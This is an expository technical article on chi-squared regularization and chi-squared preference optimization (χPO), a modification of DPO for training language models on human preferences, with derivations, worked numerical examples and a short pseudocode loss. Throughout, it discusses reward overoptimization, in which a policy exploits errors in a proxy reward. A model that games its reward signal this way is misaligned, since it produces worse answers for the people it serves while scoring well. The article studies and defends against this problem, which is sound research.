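# Chi-squared regularization and chi-squared preference optimization (χPO)

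## What must a reader know about preference training and overoptimization?

Chi-squared regularization is a technique for training language models on human preferences while keeping them close to behaviour that the preference data cover. Developers start from a model that already follows instructions, collect judgments about which of two answers is better, and adjust the model to give the better kind of answer more often. The judgments cover a tiny share of what the model could write, so training normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the KL divergence. Chi-squared regularization replaces or supplements this with a penalty that grows much faster when the trained model favours answers that the starting model rarely gave. The best-known method of this kind is chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), which Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) derived in *Correcting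 the Mythos of KL-Regularization* by changing one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular training method.

### Prompts, responses and comparisons

The theory treats a language model as a *policy* π, which gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). A whole response counts as a single choice, whatever its length. Preference training begins with a *reference policy* π_ref, usually a pretrained model that developers have trained further on good example answers. For each prompt, the reference policy generates two responses, and a person marks the better one. This yields a fixed dataset of n triples (x, y⁺, y⁻), each containing a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Training on this dataset is called *offline* because nobody collects new judgments as the model changes.

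To get from choices to numbers, most work relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden true reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y to y′ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The model rules out cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. It also fixes rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, since adding 5 to the reward of every response leaves the gaps, and therefore the predictions, unchanged.

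The classical procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then has two steps. Developers first fit a *reward model* r̂, normally a neural network, by maximum likelihood. That means choosing the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable:

r̂ = the r that maximizes Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), summed over the dataset.

They then adjust the policy by reinforcement learning to maximize the KL-regularized objective

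E_π[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E_π is an average over prompts and over the responses that π gives. The KL divergence is the average under π of log z, where z = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) is the *density ratio*, the factor by which training has made a response more likely. A larger regularization strength β holds the policy closer to π_ref. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the responses, since unpenalized training might collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

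### From the KL objective to DPO

RLHF is cumbersome. It needs a separate reward network, and it needs a steady supply of samples from the policy during training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both, starting from the known exact solution of the KL-regularized objective:

1. For a reward r, the best policy is π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one.
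2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log z + β log Z(x).
3. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the gap: r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β log z⁺ − β log z⁻.
4. Putting this gap into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives a loss that contains only the policy and the reference policy.

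The DPO loss is therefore

L(π) = −Σ log σ(β log z⁺ − β log z⁻).

No separate reward network remains. The quantity β log z plays its part, and the literature calls it the *implicit reward*.

Suppose π_ref gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.04, and training moves these to 0.03 and 0.02. The density ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, so the difference of their logarithms is log 3, about 1.10. At β = 1, the policy now implies a 75% chance that a person picks the preferred response, and the loss on this pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.29. At β = 0.1, the same shift implies a chance of only 53%. To express a 75% preference at β = 0.1, the preferred response's density ratio z⁺ would have to be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times the rejected one's z⁻. A fairly mild human preference can therefore justify a very large shift in probability when β is this small. *Coverage Improvement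 and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard implementations use β between 0.01 and 0.1.

### Overoptimization

A reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgment, and optimizing a policy hard against it eventually lowers the true quality of the policy's responses. This fall in quality is called *overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) named and measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked both scores. As the proxy score climbed, the gold score rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning,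 the gold score followed the curve d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy.

The gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was about the same with or without the KL penalty, so Gao and colleagues likened the penalty's effect to stopping training early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings.

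DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses at seven values of β, with GPT-4 as the judge. As KL divergence increased, quality again rose and then fell, though the largest model showed little or no decline under one of the losses, IPO.

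The usual explanation for overoptimization is limited data coverage. The reference policy generated the responses being compared, so the reward estimate is reliable for the kinds of responses that policy often gives, but is an extrapolation for others. Some extrapolated rewards will be too high and some too low, and optimizing for high estimates disproportionately selects responses whose rewards are overestimated. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the loss from optimizing a proxy instead of the true reward grows as the proxy's error increases and as the penalty weight β shrinks.

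Rafailov and colleagues use a toy case with one prompt and three possible responses to show how a gap in the data affects DPO. In their dataset, one person preferred y₁ to y₂, another preferred y₂ to y₁, and nobody compared y₃ with anything. The DPO loss depends only on how the policy divides probability between y₁ and y₂, and an even division minimizes it. A policy that gives each of them a probability of one half achieves this, but so does a policy that gives them equal, vanishing probability and puts everything else on y₃, because the loss does not penalize probability on y₃.

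Even within well-covered data, a reward model can learn a spurious pattern, such as a link between length and quality, and then reward padding. Coverage arguments, and the chi-squared penalty that rests on them, apply mainly to extrapolation errors.

### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

A model overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same kind, which held-out data reveal. Held-out data can fail to reveal overoptimization, because the problem lies in responses that the trained policy gives but the reference policy seldom gave. Huang and colleagues call it a counterfactual phenomenon because the dataset does not record what people would have said about the alternatives. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes it as the alignment version of covariate shift, a change in inputs between training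 and use.

The experiments fit this distinction fairly well. In the summarization runs with a loose KL constraint, quality peaked about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then declined. The model had not yet seen any comparison twice, so memorization through repetition cannot be the cause. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues also found no discernible link between the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs and the quality of the policy's summaries. Gao and colleagues found that training the reward model for four passes instead of one left the gold score unchanged, while a single pass over four times as much data improved it substantially because it added information about responses, which was scarce.

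### What fresh feedback changes

When the policy moves toward responses that the preference data doesn't cover, an obvious remedy is to collect judgments of those responses. *Online* training does this in rounds: the current policy generates new pairs of responses, a person or another model labels which is better, and the next update uses those labels. A response whose reward was overestimated soon appears in a comparison and loses, which lowers its estimated reward.

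Kim and colleagues tested this on summarization with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Online DPO ran for five rounds, and in each round a larger reward model labelled new pairs. Offline DPO made five passes over the pairs from the first round. The online policy did much better than the offline one, which levelled off early and got worse after its first pass. The gap was smaller in a chat experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated chat benchmark, rose from 32% to 41% after three passes of offline DPO, and from 32% to 45% after three rounds of online DPO.

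Their theory explains the advantage through coverage that improves during training. Let C measure how poorly the starting policy covers the target policy. To get within a distance ε of the target, an offline learner needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. An online learner needs only about C log(1/ε) + 1/ε², because each round starts from a policy that covers the target better than the last. Poor coverage therefore no longer multiplies the 1/ε² comparisons needed for precision.

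"Online" can also be used in a weaker sense, for sampling new responses but scoring them with a reward model trained on the old data. Even this helps. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proved that DPO can fail unless the reference policy covers every response that any candidate policy might give. RLHF needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, because it samples from the current policy and can measure and limit the divergence directly.

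However, coverage may not fully explain the gap between online and offline training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, also compared the two with a reward signal learned from the same fixed dataset. Online training generally gave better results at equal KL divergence on four datasets. They tested whether the more diverse coverage of online samples accounted for this gap and did not find that explanation convincing, though offline training did improve when its data came from a policy close to the one at the start of training.

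Fresh labels are costly and often unavailable, which is why the offline problem still matters.

### Measuring divergence and coverage

An *f-divergence* measures how far π has moved from π_ref by averaging a function of the density ratio. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0,

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = E_ref[f(z)],

where E_ref is the average over responses from the reference policy. Choosing f(z) = z log z gives the KL divergence. (Since π = z · π_ref, the average of z log z under π_ref equals the average of log z under π.) This version, with the trained policy first, also goes by the name *reverse KL*. Choosing f(z) = ½(z − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence:

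D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · E_ref[(z − 1)²].

Some papers leave out the factor of one half, which doubles the value. The family has many other members, and *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) extended DPO to a broad class of them. Reverse KL is the usual default.

The chi-squared divergence has a close relative that says directly how well the data cover a policy. The *coverage coefficient* of π is the average density ratio under π itself:

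C^π = E_π[z] = 1 + 2 · D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref).

The second equality follows from expanding the square, since z averages 1 under π_ref. A policy identical to π_ref has a coefficient of 1. Suppose instead that a policy always gives one particular response. If the reference policy gives that response half the time, then z = 1/(1/2) = 2 and the coefficient is 2. If the reference policy gives it once in a thousand times, the coefficient is 1000. In a dataset of 500 pairs (1000 responses), the common response appears about 500 times and the rare one about once.

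The coverage coefficient also shows how a small error in the reward estimate becomes a large one. Suppose the estimate is perfect except that it overrates the rare response by 1. The average error over the reference policy's responses is then 0.001, which a held-out test would hardly detect. If a policy always gives the rare response, the average error over its responses is 1, which is larger by a factor of 1000, the coverage coefficient.

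### Missing information or bad use of it?

The standard way to handle uncertain rewards in offline reinforcement learning is *pessimism*, which means scoring a policy lower where the data leave its reward uncertain. If one response has an estimated reward of 0.6 from 500 observations and another has an estimate of 0.9 from a single observation, a greedy method picks the second. A pessimistic method might subtract one over the square root of the number of observations from each estimate, which lowers the first to about 0.56 and the second to −0.1, so it picks the first. Theorists have proved that pessimism protects against overoptimization in simplified settings. Huang and colleagues see the difficulty as quantifying the uncertainty for a large language model efficiently enough to use in training.

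No algorithm can learn from a few hundred comparisons whether a one-in-a-million response is good. Huang and colleagues ask whether this missing information makes overoptimization unavoidable for any offline method, or whether existing algorithms make poor use of the data they have. If it is unavoidable, only more data can fix it. But a method might still do as well as the best policy that the data cover properly, by not favoring responses the data leave out. In that case, a better objective could help even with the same comparisons.

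## How does a chi-squared penalty differ from a KL penalty?

The penalty is the obvious part of the objective to change because it is meant to keep the policy near responses that the data cover. KL and chi-squared penalties both depend only on the density ratio z and are zero when the policy equals π_ref. They differ in how fast they grow when z is large.

### The penalty on a single response

Both divergences are averages over responses from the trained policy:

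KL = E_π[log z] and D_χ² = E_π[(z − 1)/2].

Rearranging C^π = E_π[z] = 1 + 2 · D_χ² gives D_χ² = E_π[(z − 1)/2]. So each response contributes (z − 1)/2 to the chi-squared average, compared with log z to the KL average.

| Density ratio z | KL: log z | Chi-squared: (z − 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 1000 | 6.9 | 499.5 |

Huang and colleagues drop the half and the constant from their objective and use z itself, which only rescales β.

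For a policy close to π_ref, the KL and chi-squared divergences are almost equal. At a probability ratio z = π/π_ref of 2, the chi-squared penalty is smaller than the KL penalty, and it stays smaller until z reaches about 3.5. Making a response ten times more likely always adds 2.3 to its KL penalty, but when the chi-squared penalty is already large, it multiplies that penalty by about ten. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, plotted both penalties against log z, where KL rises linearly and chi-squared rises exponentially.

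When people say that chi-squared regularization penalizes "low-probability" responses, they mean responses that are rare under the reference policy and that training has made much more likely. Almost any 200-word answer has a tiny probability under any language model, but if π and π_ref give it the same probability, the density ratio z is 1 and the penalty is zero. A response that π_ref gives half the time can never have a density ratio above 2.

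Response length also matters, because the density ratio of a response is the product of the ratios of its tokens, the words and word fragments the model produces one at a time. If training makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, z is about 17,000. The KL penalty is then 9.8, while the chi-squared penalty is about 8,600.

### The best policy under each penalty

Suppose we know the reward of every response to a prompt and want the policy that maximizes average reward minus β times the divergence. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot increase this objective. So the reward minus the marginal penalty must equal the same number, λ, for every response to which the policy gives positive probability.

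For KL, this condition leads to the solution that DPO starts from. For chi-squared, the marginal penalty is β(z − 1), because the derivative of ½(z − 1)² is z − 1. The two solutions are:

- KL: π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ)/β)
- Chi-squared: π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · max(0, 1 + (r(x, y) − λ)/β)

In each case, λ is set so that the probabilities sum to one. Under chi-squared, if no response's probability is clipped to zero, λ is the average reward of the reference policy's responses. A response whose reward exceeds this average by β then doubles in probability, and one whose reward exceeds it by 2β triples.

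The KL formula is exponential in the reward and never reaches zero. The chi-squared formula is linear, and a response whose reward is more than β below λ gets a probability of exactly zero. (That zero breaks the step by which DPO reads rewards off density ratios, so χPO keeps some KL in its penalty.)

If rewards lie between 0 and R, the chi-squared policy can multiply a response's probability by at most 1 + R/β, and the KL policy can multiply it by up to exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is 21 for chi-squared and 485 million for KL. Huang and colleagues show that adding a KL term to the chi-squared penalty keeps the chi-squared limit at the same order of magnitude.

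Chi-squared is not always more cautious than KL, because at the same β it can follow the reward more closely among common responses. Suppose π_ref gives each of two responses half the time, and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.05, the KL policy gives the better response 88% of the time. The chi-squared policy always gives it, because the penalty for a ratio of z = 2 is small.

### A one-in-a-billion error

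Suppose π_ref gives some response with probability 10⁻⁹. The reward model wrongly scores it 1 and correctly scores every other response 0. The model's mean squared error over responses from π_ref is only 10⁻⁹, so by any ordinary test it is nearly perfect.

At β = 0.05, the KL policy multiplies the bad response's weight by e²⁰, or about 485 million. This raises the weight to 0.485, while all other responses have a total weight of almost exactly 1, so the policy gives the bad response with probability 0.485/1.485, or about 33%. The chi-squared policy multiplies the bad response's probability by 21, to about 2 in 100 million.

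The KL-optimal policy has a KL divergence of about 6.1 from π_ref, so with β = 0.05 its penalty is 0.31, slightly less than the 0.33 it gains in estimated reward. Its chi-squared divergence from π_ref is about 53 million, so a chi-squared penalty with the same β would be 2.7 million.

The outcome under KL also depends very sharply on β:

| β | KL: probability of the bad response | Chi-squared: probability of the bad response |
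|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002% | 1.1 in 100 million |
| 0.05 | 33% | 2.1 in 100 million |
| 0.04 | 98.6% | 2.6 in 100 million |
| 0.01 | practically 100% | 10 in 100 million |

Whether β is small depends on the scale of the rewards, which here run from 0 to 1. The chi-squared policy would give the bad response a third of the time only if β were about 3 × 10⁻⁹.

### Why chi-squared fits the reward error

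Many possible penalties grow faster than KL. The argument for choosing chi-squared is that it measures how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy changes.

Let e(x, y) be the error of the reward model on a response. Training and testing on the reference policy's responses controls the mean squared error under π_ref, E_ref[e²]. What matters after optimization is the average error under π. Two steps connect them:

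1. Rewrite the average under π as a weighted average under π_ref: E_π[|e|] = E_ref[z · |e|].
2. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product: E_ref[z · |e|] ≤ √(E_ref[z²]) · √(E_ref[e²]).

Since E_ref[z²] = E_π[z] = C^π, the result is

E_π[|e|] ≤ √(C^π · E_ref[e²]).

The average error under the new policy is at most the square root of the product of the coverage coefficient and the mean squared error under the old policy. A chi-squared penalty is therefore a form of pessimism, because it penalizes the factor by which errors can grow.

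If we know only the mean squared error, we can't use a smaller factor, because the two sides of the inequality are equal when the error is proportional to z. The one-in-a-billion example comes very close to this worst case. Its KL-optimal policy has a coverage coefficient of about 107 million, so the bound is √(1.07 × 10⁸ × 10⁻⁹), or 0.33, and the actual average error is also 0.33.

Preference data contain information only about reward gaps between responses, so Huang and colleagues also bound the error in the estimated reward gap between a response drawn from π and one drawn from π_ref, using the same kind of expression.

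A small KL divergence gives no comparable protection. KL is never more than log C^π, so a policy with good coverage always has a small KL. The converse is false, because a policy can put modest probability on a response that is extremely rare under π_ref without increasing KL much. For example, suppose a response has a one-in-a-billion probability under π_ref. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time and otherwise follows π_ref has a KL divergence of 0.15, but its coverage coefficient is about 100,000.

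Improving the reward model barely helps when only the KL divergence is limited. Suppose the policy's KL divergence from π_ref can be at most 1, and the reward model overrates a single response by 1. If π_ref gives that response with probability 10⁻⁹, the policy can give it 5.9% of the time, for an average error of 0.059. If the probability is 10⁻¹⁸, the mean squared error under π_ref is a billion times smaller, but the policy can still give the response 2.7% of the time. Limiting the coverage coefficient to 3 instead would keep the average error to at most 0.000055 in the first case and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ in the second. If reward errors can be arbitrarily large, a limit on KL gives no finite bound on the average error.

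### What the penalty gives up

If the one-in-a-billion response really deserves its score of 1, the KL policy would earn an average reward of 0.33 and the chi-squared policy would earn practically nothing. A realistic dataset would almost certainly not contain the response, so it could not be used to check the score. Chi-squared regularization avoids rare responses whose high scores are wrong, but it also misses rare responses that are actually good.

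Under a chi-squared penalty, the policy may rarely give a good response even when the data support it well. Suppose π_ref gives an excellent response once in a thousand times, and that response has a reward of 1 while all others have 0. A dataset of 100,000 pairs would include it about 200 times, enough to establish that it is good. At β = 0.05, the chi-squared policy still gives it only 2.1% of the time, because the penalty depends on the density ratio and not on the amount of data. Huang and colleagues call this loss "bias". It occurs when β is so large that the penalty is greater than the uncertainty about good policies warrants.

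Lowering β as data accumulate fixes this. At β = 0.002, the excellent response gets 50%, while the one-in-a-billion response still gets only 5 in 10 million. A KL penalty with β = 0.145 would do about as well on these two responses, but a β that large makes the KL policy worse at choosing between common responses. If two equally common responses differ in reward by 0.1, the KL policy would choose the better one only 67% of the time, while the chi-squared policy at β = 0.002 would always choose it.

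Another limitation is that the error bound treats responses as unrelated. A reworded version of a common answer may itself be very rare, yet a reward model that has learned what makes the answer good could score it accurately. The chi-squared penalty still applies to it. Some theoretical methods use finer measures of coverage, such as how far two candidate reward functions can disagree about a response when they agree on the data. Huang and colleagues say their techniques do not appear to be able to provide guarantees based on such measures.

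In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) studied how many samples a learner needs to get within ε of the best possible value of the regularized objective, which is reward minus penalty. With a chi-squared penalty, the number is on the order of 1/(βε), times a factor for the complexity of the reward functions, and does not depend on coverage. With KL, they proved that in the worst case the number must also grow in proportion to a measure of how poorly the data cover the target policy. The results differ because the second derivative of ½(z − 1)² is 1 everywhere, while that of z log z is 1/z, which approaches zero at the large ratios z where coverage is poor. The chi-squared result applies to the regularized objective, so it does not remove the need for coverage altogether.

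However, the score here includes the penalty. The best policy by this measure already stays close to π_ref, so a learner that ignores a rare excellent response loses almost nothing. The result is about how reliably one can find the regularized optimum, which may be far from the policy with the highest true reward. Zhao and colleagues also show that a KL-regularized learner needs good coverage of only the target policy, rather than every policy, if it subtracts an explicit uncertainty estimate from each reward.

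### Origins in offline learning

The idea is older than its use in language models. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied learning from a fixed record of multi-step decisions. Their penalty averages a strongly convex function of how often the policy reaches a situation and takes an action there, divided by how often that combination appears in the data. With a quadratic, the simplest choice of function, the penalty is a chi-squared divergence up to constants.

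They gave a small example of why their method needs a penalty. Two first moves are equally good in principle, but one leads to a situation where the data contain no information about what to do next. Without the penalty, the algorithm cannot tell the two moves apart even with unlimited data, so it may pick the move that leads there and then choose badly. Three of them later worked on χPO.

Related penalties appeared in work on *contextual bandits*, problems in which a system sees a context, takes one action and observes the reward of that action only. A language model answering a prompt is one example. The standard way to estimate the value of a new policy π from old records is to average the observed rewards, weighting each by π/μ, where μ is the policy that collected the data. This estimate is right on average but very noisy. If μ takes an action 0.1% of the time, and the action appears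 once in 100 records with a reward of 1, the estimated value of always taking it is 1000/100 = 10, even if no reward can exceed 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, the coverage coefficient C^π bounds this noise, because the variance of the estimate is at most C^π/n.

*Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* (Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins, 2023) uses a penalty for this noise that ordinary supervised-learning software can optimize. The penalty is the sum over actions of π/μ, which equals the average of 1/μ under π. In simulations built from four classification datasets, it beat learning without a penalty almost every time, with a median improvement of 11.7%. An older penalty based on the estimated variance was slower and worked with only some kinds of policy, but did better on those, at 19.1%.

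The chi-squared penalty averages π/μ under π, whereas Wang and colleagues average 1/μ. Their penalty therefore depends on how rare an action is in the data, whether or not the new policy has made it more likely. With K possible actions, a policy identical to μ has a penalty of K under their method, although its coverage coefficient is 1. A penalty of K is tolerable with 20 actions, but not when the actions are all the texts a language model could write. Huang and colleagues, who cite Wang and colleagues' work as an inspiration, replaced 1/μ with π/μ for that reason.

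Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, add a small constant γ to the denominator of the weight instead of using a separate penalty. The weight becomes π/(μ + γ), which can never exceed 1/γ. With γ = 0.1, the weight of 1000 in the example above shrinks to about 10. Because rewards are never negative in their setting, smaller weights can only lower a policy's estimated value, and they lower it most for policies that rely on rare actions. The resulting pessimism is proportional to a smoothed coverage ratio that also depends on the rewards. Unlike earlier guarantees of this kind, theirs holds even if μ never takes some of the actions. However, the method needs a numerical reward for each recorded action, and preference data contain only comparisons.

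## How does χPO change DPO, and why does it keep some KL?

Like DPO, χPO computes an implicit reward from the density ratio, but it uses a different formula, derived from the chi-squared penalty. That derivation fails if chi-squared is the only penalty, so Huang and colleagues fixed it by keeping some KL.

### From a penalty to an implicit reward

DPO's derivation works because the logarithm turns the normalizing constant Z(x) into a separate term, which cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards. Most other divergences have no logarithm to separate out a constant that multiplies the density ratio, so the constant would not cancel.

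*Beyond Reverse KL* solved this problem for many f-divergences by treating the constraints on the policy separately. The probabilities must sum to one, and none of them can be negative. Each constraint gets a multiplier, a number that measures how strongly the constraint holds the policy back. At the policy that maximizes average reward minus β · D_f(π ‖ π_ref), every response then satisfies

r(x, y) = β · f′(z) + λ(x) − α(x, y),

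where f′ is the derivative of f. The multiplier λ(x) belongs to the sum constraint and is the same for every response to a prompt. The multiplier α(x, y) belongs to the rule against negative probabilities. It is zero for any response with positive probability, but it can be any non-negative number for a response with probability zero.

If the best policy gives every response some probability, α vanishes everywhere and we are left with

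r(x, y) = β · f′(z) + λ(x).

Now λ(x) cancels from the reward gap, and the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss for any such f:

L(π) = −Σ log σ(β f′(z⁺) − β f′(z⁻)).

For KL, f(z) = z log z, so f′(z) = log z + 1. The 1 also cancels, which leaves the DPO loss. *Beyond Reverse KL* proved the identity for any f whose derivative is invertible and undefined at zero, as long as π_ref gives every response positive probability. Forward KL, which swaps the roles of the two policies, meets this condition on f, but chi-squared does not.

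### Where pure chi-squared breaks the derivation

For f(z) = ½(z − 1)², the derivative is z − 1, which has the finite value −1 at zero. The best policy can therefore give a response zero probability, and it does so whenever the response's reward is more than β below λ. For those responses, α is not zero, and we can't recover the reward from the density ratio.

Suppose π_ref gives each of two responses half the time, their true rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 0.1. The best policy under chi-squared regularization always gives the better response, so the density ratios are 2 and 0. The reward gap computed from these ratios is 0.1 · (2 − 0) = 0.2, but the true gap is 1. With a gap of 0.2, people would pick the better response 55% of the time, while the true figure is 73%. The policy would be the same if the worse response had a reward of 0.8 or −5.

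With two equally common responses, one response's ratio z can't exceed 2 and the other's can't go below 0, so no policy could fit a 73% preference at this β if a DPO-style loss used z alone.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, later worked out exactly which penalties allow the DPO step. For a smooth f whose derivative has a limit at zero, finite or infinite, the step works if and only if f′(z) falls to −∞ as z approaches zero. f does not have to be convex. Chi-squared fails this condition because its derivative only falls to −1.

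### KL as a barrier

The repair is to use *mixed chi-squared regularization*, a penalty of β times the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. This sum is itself an f-divergence, with

f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z.

Its derivative is (z − 1) + (log z + 1), and the two constants cancel. What remains is the *link function* of χPO:

φ(z) = z + log z.

The logarithm falls to −∞ as z approaches zero, so the condition holds and the reward equals β · φ(z) + λ(x).

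Huang and colleagues describe KL's role here as that of a barrier, which keeps the best policy from giving any response zero probability. The barrier comes from the slope of z log z rather than its value, which is zero at z = 0. As a response's probability approaches zero, the rate at which a slight increase would reduce the penalty grows without limit, and this outweighs any finite loss of reward.

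In the example with two responses, the mixed penalty leaves the worse response a probability of 0.03%, so its density ratio is about 0.00067. This is enough to recover the true reward gap of 1, because the link value is 2.69 for the better response and −7.31 for the worse one, and 0.1 times their difference is 1.

| Density ratio z | DPO: log z | Pure chi-squared: z − 1 | χPO: z + log z |
|---|---|---|---|
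| 0.001 | −6.9 | −1.0 | −6.9 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 9 | 12.3 |
| 1000 | 6.9 | 999 | 1006.9 |

χPO follows the chi-squared column at large ratios and the DPO column at small ones. Its link function covers the whole number line and always increases, so each possible value of (r − λ)/β corresponds to exactly one density ratio.

### The loss

The two losses differ in the link function and in a clipping step:

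- DPO: L(π) = −Σ log σ(β log z⁺ − β log z⁻)
- χPO: L(π) = −Σ log σ(clip[β φ(z⁺) − β φ(z⁻)])

The difference inside the parentheses is the *margin*, the reward gap that the policy implies for the pair. If true rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the clip keeps the margin between −2R_max and 2R_max. In code, the change looks like this:

```
log_z_chosen   = sum(logp_chosen)   - sum(logp_ref_chosen)
log_z_rejected = sum(logp_rejected) - sum(logp_ref_rejected)

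phi(log_z) = log_z                  # DPO
phi(log_z) = exp(log_z) + log_z     # χPO: the changed line

margin = beta * (phi(log_z_chosen) - phi(log_z_rejected))
margin = clip(margin, -2*R_max, 2*R_max)    # χPO only
loss   = -log(sigmoid(margin))
```

χPO uses the same dataset as DPO and the same two models, and it draws no samples during training. The only new quantity is the exponential of a number that DPO already computes.

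Huang and colleagues added the clip because density ratios, and therefore implicit rewards, can be arbitrarily large. True reward gaps never exceed R_max, so the clip cannot distort a correct answer. However, a pair whose margin lies outside the clipping range contributes nothing to the gradient. With R_max = 1, this happens once the policy implies an 88% preference for either response, even if it ranks the pair wrongly. Nobody knows R_max for real human preferences, so a developer would have to guess it.

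The sums in the first two lines of the code run over the tokens of a response, and the exponential comes after the sum because χPO uses the density ratio of the whole response. This order matters much more than in DPO, where the link is a logarithm and the log ratio of a response is just the sum of its tokens' log ratios. In the earlier example of 200 tokens that each become 5% more likely, the whole response has a link value of about 17,000. Applying φ to each token and adding the results would give about 220, which is a different penalty that the derivation above does not cover. Huang and colleagues show that their analysis carries over unchanged when text generation is viewed as a sequence of token choices, as long as the loss uses the product of the token ratios.

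### The policy that χPO aims for

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, χPO should arrive at the best policy under the mixed penalty. To write that policy down, we have to solve z + log z = u for z, where u = (r(x, y) − λ(x))/β. Exponentiating both sides gives z · e^z = e^u. The *Lambert W function* is the standard name for the inverse of t · e^t, so z = W(e^u) and

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · W(exp((r(x, y) − λ(x))/β)).

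For u of 1 or more, W(e^u) lies between u/2 and u, so the density ratio grows roughly in proportion to the reward. For smaller u, the ratio behaves like e^u, as it does under KL.

The limit on the density ratio takes only a few steps to prove:

1. Both policies' probabilities sum to one, so at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less. Its link value is at most φ(1) = 1.
2. Rewards differ by at most R_max, so link values differ by at most R_max/β. No link value can exceed 1 + R_max/β.
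3. When z is at least 1, log z is not negative, so z is no larger than φ(z).

No response can therefore become more than 1 + R_max/β times as likely. For KL, the same argument limits log z to R_max/β, so the ratio can be as high as exp(R_max/β). At R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11 for χPO and 22,026 for KL. The true maximum for χPO is slightly lower, at 8.8, which comes from solving z + log z = 11. Both policies can shrink a response's probability by a factor of about exp(R_max/β).

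Adding KL to the chi-squared penalty does not bring back the weakness of using KL alone. In the earlier example of an overrated one-in-a-billion response, the best policy under the mixed penalty at β = 0.05 gives that response only 1.8 times in 100 million, slightly less often than under chi-squared alone.

Suppose we choose a family of reward functions to model people's preferences, and let DPO and χPO each use the policies that this family implies under that method's own penalty. Huang and colleagues point out that both methods then fit the same reward function by maximum likelihood and differ only in how they convert it into a policy.

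### How much KL is enough?

Adding the KL term makes the policy less likely to give the better response. In the earlier example of two equally common responses whose rewards differ by 0.1, the mixed policy at β = 0.05 gives the better one only 74% of the time, less often than under either penalty alone, because both penalties hold it close to the reference policy.

Huang and colleagues allow for a smaller dose. They put a weight γ on the KL term, so that the penalty becomes β · D_χ² + γβ · D_KL and the link function becomes

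φ_γ(z) = z + γ log z.

Standard χPO has γ = 1. With γ = 0.1, the policy in this example gives the better response 93% of the time, and the probability of the one-in-a-billion response is still only about 21 in a billion.

The theory permits any KL weight γ above 0 and up to 1. However small γ is, γ log z still falls to −∞ as z approaches 0, so the barrier remains. The guarantee against overoptimization changes only by a constant factor, because the KL divergence is at most twice the chi-squared divergence and adding the KL term can therefore at most triple the penalty on any policy. At γ = 0 the DPO step fails, but a developer who trains a separate reward model and then optimizes the policy by reinforcement learning doesn't need that step and can use a chi-squared penalty without KL.

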